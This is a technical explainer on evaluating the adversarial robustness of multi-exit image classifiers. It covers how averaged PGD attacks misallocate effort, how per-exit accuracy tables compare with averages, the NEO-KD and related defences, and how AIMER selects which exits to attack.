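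Part of the explanation is that system accuracy depends only on the exit that is used, while the mean loss covers all of them. But the cross-entropy loss is also a poor count of mistakes, because it keeps growing after an exit has already been fooled. Let p be the probability that an exit gives to the correct class. The derivative of the loss −log p with respect to the correct class's logit is −(1 − p), and with respect to the logit of a wrong class k it is that class's probability, pₖ. In terms of the pixel values, the gradient is

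∇ℓ = (1 − p) · (Σₖ qₖ∇zₖ − ∇z_c),

where z_c is the logit of the correct class, zₖ is the logit of a wrong class, and qₖ = pₖ/(1 − p). The weights qₖ add up to one, so the bracket gives the direction that raises the wrong classes relative to the correct one. The factor 1 − p scales the whole gradient.

Suppose exit 1 is already fooled and gives the correct class a probability of 0.01, while exit 2 still classifies the input correctly with a probability of 0.90. The factors are 0.99 and 0.10, so exit 1 has almost ten times as much weight in the average, although fooling it further gains nothing. For a pixel where the bracket is −1 at exit 1 and +1 at exit 2, the mean gradient is (−0.99 + 0.10)/2, or about −0.45. PGD uses only the sign, so it lowers the pixel value. This reduces the probability of the correct class at exit 1 but increases it at exit 2.

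The objective itself can be higher for the worse attack, so better optimisation would not solve the problem. In the same situation, the attacker might be able to lower the probability of the correct class from 0.01 to 0.0001 at exit 1, or from 0.90 to 0.40 at exit 2, with a wrong class on top. The mean loss rises from 2.4 to 4.7 in the first case and to 2.8 in the second. The average attack therefore lowers the probability at exit 1, which was already wrong, and leaves exit 2 correct, although the second option would have fooled both exits.

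The average attack can fail to fool any exit when a single attack would succeed. Suppose a network has two exits and two classes, and an attack can change two pixel values by a and b, each between −1 and 1. The correct class leads the wrong one by 1 + a − 0.2b at exit 1 and by 1 − 0.2a + b at exit 2, and an exit is right when its lead is positive. The average attack sets both changes to −1, which shrinks each lead to 0.2 but leaves both exits right. An attack on exit 1 sets a to −1 and b to 1, which fools exit 1 by reducing its lead to −0.2 but increases exit 2's lead to 2.2. The average attack produces a higher mean loss than the single attack, 0.60 compared with 0.45, but leaves the exit average at 100%, while the single attack lowers it to 50%.

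Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found the same weakness in tests of randomized ensembles, which consist of several separate networks and pick one at random for each picture. This is close to random inference in a multi-exit network. The standard attack maximised the expected loss, a weighted average of the networks' losses. For linear classifiers, they showed that each step of this attack is equivalent to a step against an auxiliary classifier, which blends the networks' parameters and need not belong to the ensemble. They proved that the attack can miss an adversarial example within the limit.

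Their alternative, ARC, attacks the networks one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be drawn. For each network, it estimates the nearest point where the prediction changes and moves the image past it. It keeps the move only if the expected accuracy, which is the number of right answers weighted by how often each network is drawn, does not rise. It does not use the loss to decide whether to keep a move.

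On CIFAR-10, a pair of networks had 61.10% accuracy under the standard attack, about 15 points above a single adversarially trained network's 45.66%. Under ARC, the pair's accuracy was 40.71%, about 5 points below the single network's. For three networks drawn with equal probability, accuracy fell from 43.36% under the standard attack to 14.88% under ARC. When Dbouk and Shanbhag tried to strengthen the standard attack by using ten random restarts and keeping the attempt with the highest expected loss, the pair's accuracy rose to 62.95%. A follow-up, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), presents a modified version of ARC that lowered accuracy further when all networks are equally likely.

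The effect depends on how well attacks transfer, so it may be smaller in a multi-exit network, whose exits share layers. Each of the three networks in the equal draw stayed about 87% accurate under attacks on the other two, and exit 7 of the CIFAR-100 network in *NEO-KD* held up about as well under attacks on exit 1. But an attack on exit 7 of that network also fooled the neighbouring exit 6 on 36% of the pictures tested. Distant exits can therefore differ in their weaknesses about as much as separate networks do, while neighbouring exits share more of them.

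### Why late exits can look weak

The factor 1 − p explains why an average attack keeps targeting exits it has already fooled, but it does not explain which exits those will be. Ham and colleagues observed that images aimed at a late exit usually had a higher total loss over all exits than images aimed at an early one. The max-average attack therefore tends to keep the versions made for late exits, and the average attack also concentrates on late exits. Ham and colleagues believe this is why later exits are sometimes less accurate than earlier ones, despite having more layers.

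Their figures for single attacks support this. The table below compares two seven-exit networks on CIFAR-100. One had plain adversarial training, while the other's earlier exits were also trained to copy the last one. The success rates cover only images that all seven exits classify correctly before the attack.

| Training | Accuracy under the max-average attack, exit 1 / exit 7 | Success rate of an attack on the exit itself, exit 1 / exit 7 |
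|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 28.04% / 24.77% | 81.55% / 80.03% |
| With copying of the last exit | 27.36% / 19.28% | 79.38% / 81.18% |

Under the max-average attack, exit 7 of the second network scores 8 points less than exit 1. When a separate attack targets each exit, the difference is less than 2 points. Exit 7 is hardly easier to fool than exit 1, so most of its low score probably comes from the max-average attack's tendency to target late exits. The two measures cover different sets of pictures, so other causes may also contribute.

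An attack that favours late exits may also fool fewer exits than it could. In the network with plain adversarial training, the attack on exit 7 succeeded at 28.8% of the exits on average, counting the targeted exit, and the attack on exit 4 succeeded at 34.1%. Middle exits are better targets because they have near neighbours on both sides. An attack that picks versions by their loss can reject a version that fools more exits, as in the made-up table of losses for cats and dogs.

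Late exits can score higher than early ones under the average attack. On ImageNet, plain adversarial training gave 18.20% at the first exit and 28.50% at the last. The factor 1 − p may also contribute to this, since it is only 0.01 for an exit that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. A confident last exit can then have almost no influence on the attack, which acts mainly on weaker exits. Comparing each exit's score under a shared attack with its score under its own attack shows whether a low score is due to a weak exit or to the choice of attack.

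### Attacks that weight the exits differently

An attacker who wants to fool several exits at once can weight them unequally, but choosing the weights at random does not help much. Hu and colleagues tried it on their best ResNet-38 and measured 44.86% accuracy, compared with 43.32% under the average attack. The weights have to adapt to the attack's progress.

A simple change is to replace the cross-entropy loss with a margin loss, the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. Its gradient has no factor 1 − p, so a fooled exit counts only as much as one that still classifies the input correctly. However, the attack can still raise the fooled exit's margin indefinitely. In one test, Ham and colleagues averaged a margin loss over all exits, but they also changed the condition for a successful attack, so the result does not show the effect of the loss alone.

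The attacker can also stop counting an exit once it is fooled, by setting its weight to zero or capping its loss. *CAAD 2018* (2018) uses a cap in attacks on several separate networks, because once a picture fools one network, a few more rounds make it fool that network even more thoroughly. Beyond a threshold, a network's loss no longer changes, so the attack does not favour one target. If fooled exits are removed completely, a later step taken to fool another exit may restore their correct answers. The attack then has to include them again, and this may happen repeatedly.

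Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, try to avoid this by making the shift gradual. They start from a known method that looks for the shortest weighted combination of the networks' gradients. Unless that combination is zero, a small enough step along it raises every loss at once. This method makes no distinction between networks that are already fooled and those that are not, so much of the effort is wasted. Bui and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the weights of the fooled networks. Because all the weights add up to one, the penalty simplifies to

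Ω(w) = Σ wᵢ² + (Σ wᵢ)²/u,

where both sums run over the fooled networks and u is the number that still hold. For three networks with equal weights, one of them fooled, the penalty is 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6. It falls to zero when the fooled network has no weight. The search for a direction that raises all losses pulls the other way and can leave a fooled network with some weight, which helps to keep it fooled.

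Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, shift the weights towards whichever network is hardest to fool. If Lᵢ is the loss of network i, K is the number of networks and δ is the change to the picture, their attack solves

max over δ of min over w of [Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ(x + δ) + (γ/2)‖w − 1/K‖²],

where the weights wᵢ are not negative and add up to one. The minimum over w puts the most weight on the lowest loss, which belongs to the network that is holding out best. The last term pulls the weights back towards equality. A very large γ gives the average attack, and γ = 0 puts all the weight on one network, which makes the attack unstable. In each round, the program takes one PGD step on the picture with the weights fixed, then one step on the weights with the picture fixed.

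They tested this against four separate MNIST networks, with a limit of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Weights | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D | Pictures that fool all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.05% | 0.07% | 41.10% | 35.03% | 48.17% |
| Min-max | 2.47% | 0.37% | 7.39% | 5.81% | 90.16% |

The network columns show accuracy under attack. With equal weights, the attack fools A and B almost every time, but C and D still classify more than a third of the pictures correctly. The min-max attack is about a point weaker on A and B combined, on average, and more than 30 points stronger on C and D. Network D's weight climbed to 0.45, then settled near 0.30 once the attack had made progress against it. Both attacks used a margin loss, which removes the factor 1 − p, but this was not enough to make equal weights effective.

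The min-max attack suits an attacker who needs one picture to fool every exit. Such a picture existed for most of the pictures in the MNIST test, but when none exists, the method can do badly. In the example with two pixel values, no permitted change fools both exits, because their leads always add up to at least 0.4. The min-max attack works by raising the lower of the two losses, so it also sets both changes to −1 and fools neither exit. An attack on one exit would have halved the exit average. When the exit is chosen at random, a method that counts correct answers, such as ARC, is better. When the attacker knows which exit will be used, the attacker can ignore the others.

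More recent work keeps several altered versions of each picture instead of looking for a single one that works for everything. *MOS-Attack* (2025) combines eight loss functions to attack a network with a single output. Its benchmark takes the best of 40 attacks on each picture, with five runs for each loss. Eight altered versions per picture, optimised together, came within 0.35 percentage points of the benchmark's success rate. The objectives in that paper are loss functions, but the same approach could treat exits as objectives when no single altered picture can fool them all. *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (Tang, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to choose the weights, in order to fool other networks that the attacker cannot inspect. A white-box tester does not need this transfer, because they can compute the loss at every exit directly.

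## What does a table of exits show that the average hides?

The exit average gives every exit equal weight, so a gain at one exit can cancel a loss at another. *NEO-KD* reports a test on CIFAR-100 in which two seven-exit networks had the same exit average under attack, 40.21%. The network trained with a method called SKD was more accurate at exits 1 to 5, by 3.3 percentage points at exit 1. The one trained with NEO-KD was more accurate at exits 6 and 7, by 7.2 points at exit 7. These are top-5 accuracies, which count an answer as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring. An app that mostly answers from exit 1 would do better with SKD, and one that always runs the whole network would do better with NEO-KD.

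### The methods and the tests

The NEO-KD method adds two distillation losses to adversarial training.

With the neighbour loss, NKD, each exit learns to match its probabilities for an altered picture to the mean of those that it and its neighbours give for the original. In a seven-exit network, exit 4 copies the mean of exits 3, 4 and 5, and exit 1 copies the mean of exits 1 and 2. The mean is a better guide than a single exit's prediction. Most exits also copy a different mean, which should leave them less similar than if they all copied the last exit.

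With the orthogonal loss, EOKD, each exit learns to copy its own prediction for the original picture, but with most of the wrong classes removed. Suppose exit 1 of a three-exit network gives a picture of a cat the probabilities "cat" 0.60, "dog" 0.20, "horse" 0.15 and "deer" 0.05. Exit 1 might keep "dog", exit 2 "horse" and exit 3 "deer". After rescaling, exit 1's target is "cat" 0.75 and "dog" 0.25. On each pass through the data, the training program randomly divides the wrong classes among the exits. This is meant to make attacked exits lean towards different wrong classes, so that one altered picture fools fewer of them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) had used a similar idea for ensembles of separate networks.

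The full loss at exit i is

ℓ(original) + ℓ(altered) + γᵢ(α · NKDᵢ + β · EOKDᵢ),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, α is 3 and β is 1. The weight γᵢ is 1, or 1.5 at the later exits of the larger networks.

Ham and colleagues tested the method on five sets of pictures. They used a small three-exit network for MNIST, and versions of MSDNet with three exits for CIFAR-10, seven for CIFAR-100, and five for Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. For the main results, they trained the networks against max-average attacks with 7 steps of PGD, then tested them against both max-average and average attacks with 50 steps. The perturbation limit was 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for the two CIFAR sets and 2/255 for the other two. They compared NEO-KD with four other methods:

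- Plain adversarial training uses no distillation.
- SKD also teaches the earlier exits to copy the last one.
- ARD teaches the last exit to give altered pictures the same probabilities as the originals.
- LW restricts the weights of the classifiers at the exits.

### Different winners at different exits

These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 under the max-average attack:

| Training | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit average |
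|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 44.77% | 46.10% | 46.86% | 45.91% |
| SKD | 44.75% | 44.54% | 44.79% | 44.69% |
| ARD | 44.50% | 45.85% | 51.82% | 47.39% |
| LW | 37.38% | 35.39% | 34.85% | 35.87% |
| NEO-KD | 46.53% | 47.65% | 50.71% | 48.30% |

NEO-KD leads ARD by 0.9 points on average but trails it by 1.1 points at the last exit. ARD's results fit its design, which uses distillation only at the last exit. Compared with plain adversarial training, it gains 5.0 points there and loses about 0.3 points at each of the other exits. Its average across exits is 1.5 points higher, which is not close to the change at any single exit.

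Under the max-average attack, NEO-KD has the highest exit average on all five datasets and the highest accuracy at 19 of the 23 exits. Three of the four exceptions are last exits. Someone who always runs the whole network would choose SKD on MNIST (97.08% against 96.62%) and ARD on both CIFAR sets. ARD's lead on CIFAR-100 is only about half a point (29.08% against 28.54%), and another training run might reverse it. Ham and colleagues averaged several runs, but their tables do not show the variation between them.

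The same method can also rank first both on average and at every exit. On ImageNet, NEO-KD has the highest accuracy at every exit under both attacks, but its lead over the next-best method under the max-average attack ranges from 0.06 points at exit 3 to 3.33 points at exit 5.

Sometimes one exit accounts for most of a lead in average accuracy. In an additional test, Ham and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 networks against the average attack. NEO-KD and SKD have the same top-5 average, but NEO-KD leads by 15.63% to 14.77% in average top-1 accuracy, which requires the right class to rank first. SKD is ahead at exits 1 and 2 but 5.3 points behind at exit 7. Exit 7 alone contributes 0.75 points of NEO-KD's 0.86-point lead.

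Accuracy at each exit also shows more clearly how the two NEO-KD losses work together. The table below gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under the average attack.

| Added losses | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NKD alone | +2.01 | +1.25 | −0.47 | +0.93 |
| EOKD alone | −0.74 | −0.32 | −2.02 | −1.03 |
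| Both | +3.67 | +3.96 | +4.84 | +4.16 |

Ham and colleagues note that combining the two losses gains more than the sum of their separate effects, which the averages already show. But the difference is by far the largest at exit 3, the last exit. Each loss alone lowers accuracy there, and their separate effects add up to a drop of about 2.5 points, yet together they raise accuracy by 4.8 points. Ham and colleagues explain this by the losses' complementary roles, with NKD supplying good targets and EOKD making the exits less alike, but that doesn't explain why the last exit benefits most.

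### A weak exit behind a high average

On MNIST, a network trained with plain adversarial training averages 92.75% accuracy across its exits under the average attack, an average error rate of 7.25%. Exit 1 misclassifies 14.83% of the pictures, about twice the average error rate and about five times the 2.80% at exit 3.

Testing on ordinary pictures would barely reveal this. Without an attack, exit 1 classifies 98.14% of them correctly and exit 3 99.55%. The attack lowers accuracy by about 13 points at exit 1 but only 2.4 at exit 3. NEO-KD raises the average across exits to 93.50% under attack, but exit 1 still misclassifies 13.83% of the pictures. Early exits are meant to handle as many pictures as possible, and BranchyNet's first exit handled 94.3% of them on MNIST, so the weakest exit may also handle the most pictures.

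The first exit can be at very different depths in different networks. *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need* (2023) recorded the exit at which adversarial examples changed a network's answer. The VGG network in that study had its first exit after the second layer, while the other networks did more computation before theirs. The study found that placing the first exit nearer the input can make early exits more robust. A difference in robustness at "exit 1" between two architectures may therefore partly reflect the exits' depths.

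### A reversed ranking, exit by exit

The reversal between SKD and plain adversarial training on Tiny-ImageNet (30.74% against 31.84% under the max-average attack, 28.27% against 27.61% under the average attack) mostly disappears at the separate exits. The table shows the differences in percentage points:

| SKD compared with plain training | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit 4 | Exit 5 | Exit average |
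|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-average attack | +1.74 | +0.86 | −2.02 | −3.02 | −3.06 | −1.10 |
| Average attack | +3.18 | +1.92 | −0.20 | +0.08 | −1.66 | +0.66 |

Under both attacks, SKD is better at exits 1 and 2 and worse at exits 3 and 5. Exit 4 is the only one where the better method depends on the attack, and SKD leads there by 0.08 points under the average attack. The ranking of the averages reverses because SKD's early gains are larger and its late losses smaller under the average attack. A developer who knows which exit an app will use can mostly ignore the reversal.

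In the other reversal, between ARD and plain training on ImageNet, the ranking does change at three of the five exits. ARD leads at exits 2, 3 and 4 under the max-average attack, by up to 1.8 points, but trails at all five exits under the average attack. Knowing which exit an app will use therefore settles the choice between the two methods only for exits 1 and 5, where plain training is better under both attacks.

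### Weighting exits by use

If a network uses some exits more than others, the average can give those exits more weight, and this can change which defence scores highest. Ham and colleagues also compared NEO-KD with PGD-TE, a defence designed for networks with one output. They adapted PGD-TE to multi-exit networks by attacking the mean loss of all exits during training. The results below are for CIFAR-10 under the max-average attack. The last column assumes that two thirds of the pictures leave at exit 1 and one sixth at each of the other exits.

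| Training | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit average | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-TE | 48.73% | 46.00% | 46.85% | 47.19% | 48.0% |
| NEO-KD | 46.53% | 47.65% | 50.71% | 48.30% | 47.4% |

NEO-KD's average is 1.1 points higher than PGD-TE's with equal weights and about half a point lower with the other weights. PGD-TE has the higher average when exit 1 handles more than about 56% of the pictures and exits 2 and 3 split the rest equally.

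The two-thirds split comes from an example in *NEO-KD* of setting confidence thresholds for a small computation budget. The operator runs 3,000 validation pictures through exit 1, sorts them by confidence and uses the 2,000th-highest value as the threshold. The other 1,000 go on to exit 2, where the 500th-highest confidence becomes the next threshold. The last 500 leave at exit 3.

However, even these weighted means are not system accuracies, because the network doesn't assign pictures to exits at random. Let sᵣ be the share of pictures that leave at exit r, aᵣ the accuracy of that exit on all pictures, and bᵣ its accuracy on the pictures that leave there. Then

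weighted mean = Σᵣ sᵣaᵣ and system accuracy = Σᵣ sᵣbᵣ.

A table of exits gives each exit's accuracy on all pictures (a), but system accuracy depends on each exit's accuracy on the pictures that leave there (b). In the example, exit 1 of the NEO-KD network is right on 46.53% of all pictures, and two thirds of the pictures leave there. Its accuracy on those pictures is 69.8% if they include every picture it classifies correctly, and 19.8% if they include every picture it misclassifies. The other two exits could each be right on anything from none to all of the pictures they answer. With the same table and the same share of pictures leaving at each exit, system accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 13.2% to 79.9%.

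A test without attacks shows this difference in practice. *Adaptive AI* (2026) describes a version of MobileNetV2 for small devices, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. With one training method, exit 1 was right on only 21.4% of all pictures, and the last exit, exit 4, on about 80.5%. With the method chosen instead, which gave better early exits, and a confidence threshold of 0.9, the network's system accuracy was 80.7%, 0.4 points higher than when it always used exit 4. Since accuracy rose with depth, no weighted mean of the exits' accuracies could have exceeded exit 4's. The exit rule did better because it let early exits answer pictures they were likely to get right, including some that exit 4 got wrong.

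On ordinary pictures, exits are usually more accurate when they are confident, so b tends to be higher than a at early exits. An attack can make an exit confidently wrong. In that case, b may fall below a, and the weighted mean would be too high.

Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Efficiency and Safety*, avoid the problem by defining robustness by the answer the network returns. They use formal verification, which tries to prove that no permitted change to a picture can alter that answer. A change counts as an adversarial example only if a wrong class passes the confidence threshold at an early exit or wins at the last exit, and the original answer has not passed the threshold at any earlier exit. If exit 1 has already returned the right answer, a mistake at exit 3 does not matter, although it would lower exit 3's score in a table.

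Elboher and colleagues varied only the confidence threshold of a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 0.005. Among the pictures the verifier could decide, the share proven robust rose with the threshold. The exits stayed the same, so a table of each exit's accuracy under the same attack would not have changed. In another test, they compared two versions of ResNet-18, each with one early exit. The version with the earlier exit was robust in 53% of the decided cases and the other in 44%. But the verifier could not decide 190 and 227 of the 420 cases respectively, so the true order could be the reverse.

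Training can account for the same difference. *Confidence-gated training for efficient early-exit neural networks* (2025) replaces the fixed weights on the exits' losses with weights that depend on where each picture would leave the network. Later exits then have less influence on training for pictures that would have left the network earlier.

### When the average is a fair summary

Under anytime prediction, the deadline that determines the exit is usually unrelated to what is in the picture. In that case, b equals a on average. If the attacker has to finalise the picture before knowing the deadline, the mean accuracy across exits, weighted by the probability of each deadline, equals the accuracy that users can expect.

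The exit average is easiest to justify in the anytime setting, for which Ham and colleagues report it. A researcher who publishes a general training method cannot know the deadlines of every future app, and without that information it is reasonable to weight the exits equally. A single score also makes it easy to compare many methods. But publishing the accuracy at each exit as well takes almost no extra work, and it lets anyone who knows their app's deadlines calculate a better average for that app.

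For dynamic inference, Ham and colleagues measured system accuracy directly. They tried 100 threshold settings, from small computation budgets to large ones, and plotted accuracy against computation. NEO-KD had the highest accuracy at every budget under both attacks. On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training reached at most 41.21% accuracy under the average attack, using 20.46 million operations per picture. NEO-KD reached the same accuracy with 10.59 million, or 48% fewer. The corresponding reductions were 82% on CIFAR-100 and 50% on Tiny-ImageNet.

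The accuracy at each exit helps explain the CIFAR-10 saving. Under the average attack, exit 1 of the NEO-KD network classifies 41.67% of the pictures correctly, more than any exit achieves after plain training (41.42% at most). NEO-KD can therefore answer more pictures early without falling below the target. The comparison is inexact because the network combines exits in this setting, partly to make up for weak late ones. The attacks also raised the mean loss of the separate exits rather than that of the combined answer, so attacking the combined answer might lower the curves.

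Ham and colleagues also used the exit average to tune their method. They tried 13 pairs of values for α and β and chose the pair with the highest average adversarial accuracy on test pictures. That pair's scores, 28.96% under the max-average attack and 22.88% under the average attack, are also the main results for CIFAR-100. Using the same pictures to choose a pair and to report its accuracy tends to make the result look too good. An accuracy near 29% on 10,000 pictures has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the best of 13 equally good candidates with independent errors of that size would look about 0.75 points better than it is. The errors are not independent, because all candidates were tested on the same pictures, but chance differences between training runs also matter.

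NEO-KD leads ARD by 1.0 point on CIFAR-100 under the max-average attack, and a bias of this size could account for much of that lead. Its 4.2-point lead under the average attack is too large for the bias to explain. Ham and colleagues used the same α and β on the other four datasets, so those results don't have this bias. Tuning on the average may also have favoured some exits over others, so a developer who cares mainly about exit 1 might have chosen different values of α and β.

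### What low transfer protects

The accuracies so far come from attacks that take all exits into account. Ham and colleagues' matrix of success rates on CIFAR-100 shows how often an attack on one exit also fools the others. With plain adversarial training, the attacks fooled the target exit on 73% to 82% of the pictures and the other exits on an average of 23.7%. With NEO-KD, the average for the other exits was 20.1%.

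Ham and colleagues attribute the lower figure to less dependence between the exits. But attacks on the NEO-KD network also succeeded less often at the exits they targeted. The table below shows success rates averaged over all seven attacks. Its last column is the rate at the other exits divided by the rate at the targeted exit.

| Training | Target exit | Other exits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 77.2% | 23.7% | 0.31 |
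| SKD | 74.6% | 33.4% | 0.45 |
| NKD alone | 65.1% | 22.8% | 0.35 |
| NEO-KD | 60.8% | 20.1% | 0.33 |

NEO-KD lowered the attack success rate by 21% at the target exit and by 15% at the others. Relative to how often attacks succeed, transfer was slightly higher than with plain training, so most of the improvement seems to come from exits being harder to fool rather than failing more independently. The orthogonal loss appears to have its intended effect, though a small one. Adding it to NKD lowered the success rate by 7% at the target exit and by 12% at the others. SKD clearly increases transfer by either measure, which makes sense because all its earlier exits learn to copy the same one.

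An average over the other exits hides differences between them, just as an average of accuracies does. With plain training, the rates that average 23.7% range from 12.6%, at exit 6 when the attack targets exit 1, to 41.7%, at exit 7 when it targets exit 6. An attacker who misses the right exit by one therefore still has a good chance of success.

Low transfer helps when the attacker targets one exit and the network's prediction comes from another, especially a distant one. It does not protect the targeted exit. Direct attacks still fooled the exits of the NEO-KD network on 55% to 67% of the pictures tested. In *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game*, exit 3 of a CIFAR-10 network classified 75.4% of the pictures correctly when PGD targeted exit 1, and 45.9% when it targeted exit 3. Low transfer also does not stop an attacker from targeting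 all exits together. Under such an attack, NEO-KD's average accuracy across exits was 22.88% on CIFAR-100.

The same pattern appears in networks without adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, added a simple classifier at each layer of a 152-layer network for CIFAR-10 and attacked the classifiers one at a time. Accuracy fell to zero at the layer under attack. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mainly affected layers in the same part of the network. When the attack targeted the final answer, most earlier layers still recognised the original class.

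This suggests a defence that combines the answers of many layers. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) measures adversarial accuracy at every layer, selects the most accurate middle layers and lets them vote, leaving out the weak final layers. But a layer that does well when an attack targets the final answer may do badly when an attack targets that layer directly, so this selection is reliable only if the attacker does not know about the vote.

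Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a more elaborate combination called CrossMax. For each class, it adjusts the layers' scores and uses the third-highest, so that a large error in one layer cannot determine the answer. The network also processes several noisy copies of each picture at different resolutions. Their best version combined three such networks and, without adversarial training, was about 72% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack.

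Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained single networks with the published code and measured accuracies of 61.8% and 47.9% under AutoAttack. Attacks designed for this defence lowered these accuracies to about 11% and 14%. The main change was to compute the attack with a simple mean of the layers' scores instead of CrossMax, then use the resulting pictures against the full defence. CrossMax had made the gradients a poor guide for the attacker, whereas the mean gave useful ones and included all the chosen layers at once. On CIFAR-10, this change alone lowered accuracy under PGD from 54.0% to 32.6%. Most of the remaining drop came from averaging gradients over the random noise, running more steps and using a different loss. Zhang and colleagues tested only 100 pictures, but the drop is far larger than their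 reported uncertainty of two to three points.

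## What changes when the attacker targets the exit that is used?

An attack on exit 1 does little damage to a network that answers from exit 3. A tester who ignores which exit the network uses can therefore report an accuracy that a better-informed attacker would easily lower. Xu and colleagues call this problem attack-defence mismatch and treat the choice of exits as a game between the attacker and the network. They use this game to derive a test, AIMER, which reduces the mismatch, and a defence, NEED, which tries to maximise it.

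### Attacks on any group of exits

Single attacks target one exit and average attacks target all of them. Xu and colleagues add everything in between. In their partial attack, the attacker selects any group E of exits and looks for

x_E = argmax over x′ in B(x) of (1/|E|) Σ ℓᵢ(x′),

where the sum runs over the exits in E, |E| is their number and B(x) is the set of permitted pictures. Each exit can be in the group or out of it, and the empty group does not count, so a network with L exits has 2^L − 1 groups. That makes 15 groups for four exits and 127 for seven. The network can also answer from the mean logits of any group.

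Suppose a network answers from exits 2 and 3 together. The attacker can miss this group in four ways:

- The attacker targets too few exits, such as exit 2 alone. Exit 3 can then partly correct the mean.
- The attacker targets too many exits, such as exits 1, 2 and 3. Part of the change goes into fooling exit 1, which does not affect the answer.
- The attacker targets entirely different exits, such as exit 1 alone. Any damage then comes from transfer.
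- The two groups overlap only partly, for example when the attacker targets exits 1 and 2. The attack wastes effort on exit 1 and leaves exit 3 alone.

Xu and colleagues tested groups of neighbouring exits on a four-exit ResNet-18 and found that an attack did the most damage when it targeted exactly the group in use. They then assumed that this holds for every multi-exit network. In their supplement, they report rare exceptions, which they suspect come from measuring accuracy on too few images.

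For groups of two or more exits, however, even an exact match is not a direct attack on the returned answer. The partial attack raises the mean of the exits' separate losses, while the network answers from the mean of their logits. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so

loss of the mean logits ≤ mean of the exits' losses,

and raising the right side need not raise the left. For example, take two exits and two classes, and let the lead be the correct class's logit minus the wrong one's. An altered picture with leads of −6 and +7 has a mean loss of 3.0, but its mean lead is +0.5, so the combined answer is right. An altered picture with a lead of −1 at both exits has a mean loss of only 1.3, but the combined answer is wrong. The partial attack would settle on the picture that fails. A tester can avoid this by calculating the loss from the mean logits.

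### How AIMER selects the attack

AIMER stands for "adaptive evaluation of multi-exit robustness". It leaves the attack algorithm unchanged and selects only the exits to target. It uses a payoff matrix, which extends the target-by-reading matrix from single exits to groups, so a four-exit network has 15 × 15 = 225 entries. The procedure is as follows:

1. Find how often the network answers from each group. Under static inference, one group has probability 1. Under random inference, the attacker knows the probabilities. Under dynamic inference, the tester runs an average attack on a small sample and counts where the altered pictures leave the network.
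2. Estimate the payoff matrix by attacking each group on a sample of pictures and measuring the accuracy of every group.
3. For each row, calculate the mean accuracy, weighted by the probabilities from step 1.
4. Select the row with the lowest mean. If several rows tie, choose one of them at random.
5. Attack the test pictures on that group and measure the accuracy of the answers the network returns.

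Step 3 treats a dynamic network as if it chose its exits at random, although the exit depends on the image and can change under attack. This simplification affects only the choice of target, because step 5 runs the actual exit rule. A poor choice of target makes the attack weaker, so the measured accuracy may be too high.

AIMER also uses the same target for every picture when the best choice is clear. Its result is therefore the lowest score that any single attack produces across the 2^L − 1 possible targets. Taking the worst result for each picture over the same attacks could give a lower score.

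The number of groups limits the method to networks with few exits. Xu and colleagues needed 102 seconds to estimate the matrix for the four-exit ResNet-18. If each group took as long, a network with 12 exits and 4,095 groups would need almost eight hours. They kept the time down by using five batches of 128 pictures, which gave a mean squared error below 0.0001. With accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, that is a typical error of up to one percentage point per entry, enough to change the choice between two similar targets.

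For a small network, the whole test is still faster than one based on the max-average attack. A complete evaluation of the ResNet-18 took about 8 hours with AIMER and 30 with the max-average attack.

### Where the 13.52 points come from

According to the paper's abstract, AIMER measures robustness 13.52% lower than previous methods under AutoAttack. The figure is a difference in percentage points, and it comes from a four-exit ResNet-18 that always answers from exit 3. These are its accuracies on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255:

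| Target of the attack | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last exit only | 56.04% | 54.12% | 59.34% |
| All exits (average attack) | 52.09% | 50.51% | 56.49% |
| Max-average attack | 50.26% | 49.72% | 55.92% |
| Exit 3 only | 45.86% | 43.24% | 42.41% |
| AIMER | 45.85% | 43.21% | 42.40% |

The headline difference of 13.52 percentage points (55.92% − 42.40%) is between AIMER and the max-average attack. In the supplement, the result for attacking exit 3 is within a few hundredths of a point of AIMER's. For this network, AIMER amounts to attacking the exit that gives the answer, which a tester can do without a payoff matrix.

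Hu and colleagues attacked every exit in turn and took the lowest score, so their procedure would have found the same weakness. Xu and colleagues' baseline for the single attack targets only the last exit. The 13.52 points are therefore the error from never targeting exit 3 on its own. The main tables in *NEO-KD* also leave out attacks on single exits, using only average and max-average attacks, so their accuracy figures for single exits are probably too high for an app that always answers from one exit.

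AIMER makes less difference when the network varies its exits. Xu and colleagues also tested a five-exit VGG-16 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, with the network choosing exit 3 or exit 5 with equal probability. Under AutoAttack, the strongest of the three fixed attacks left the network 43.42% accurate and AIMER left it 40.70%, a difference of 2.7 points.

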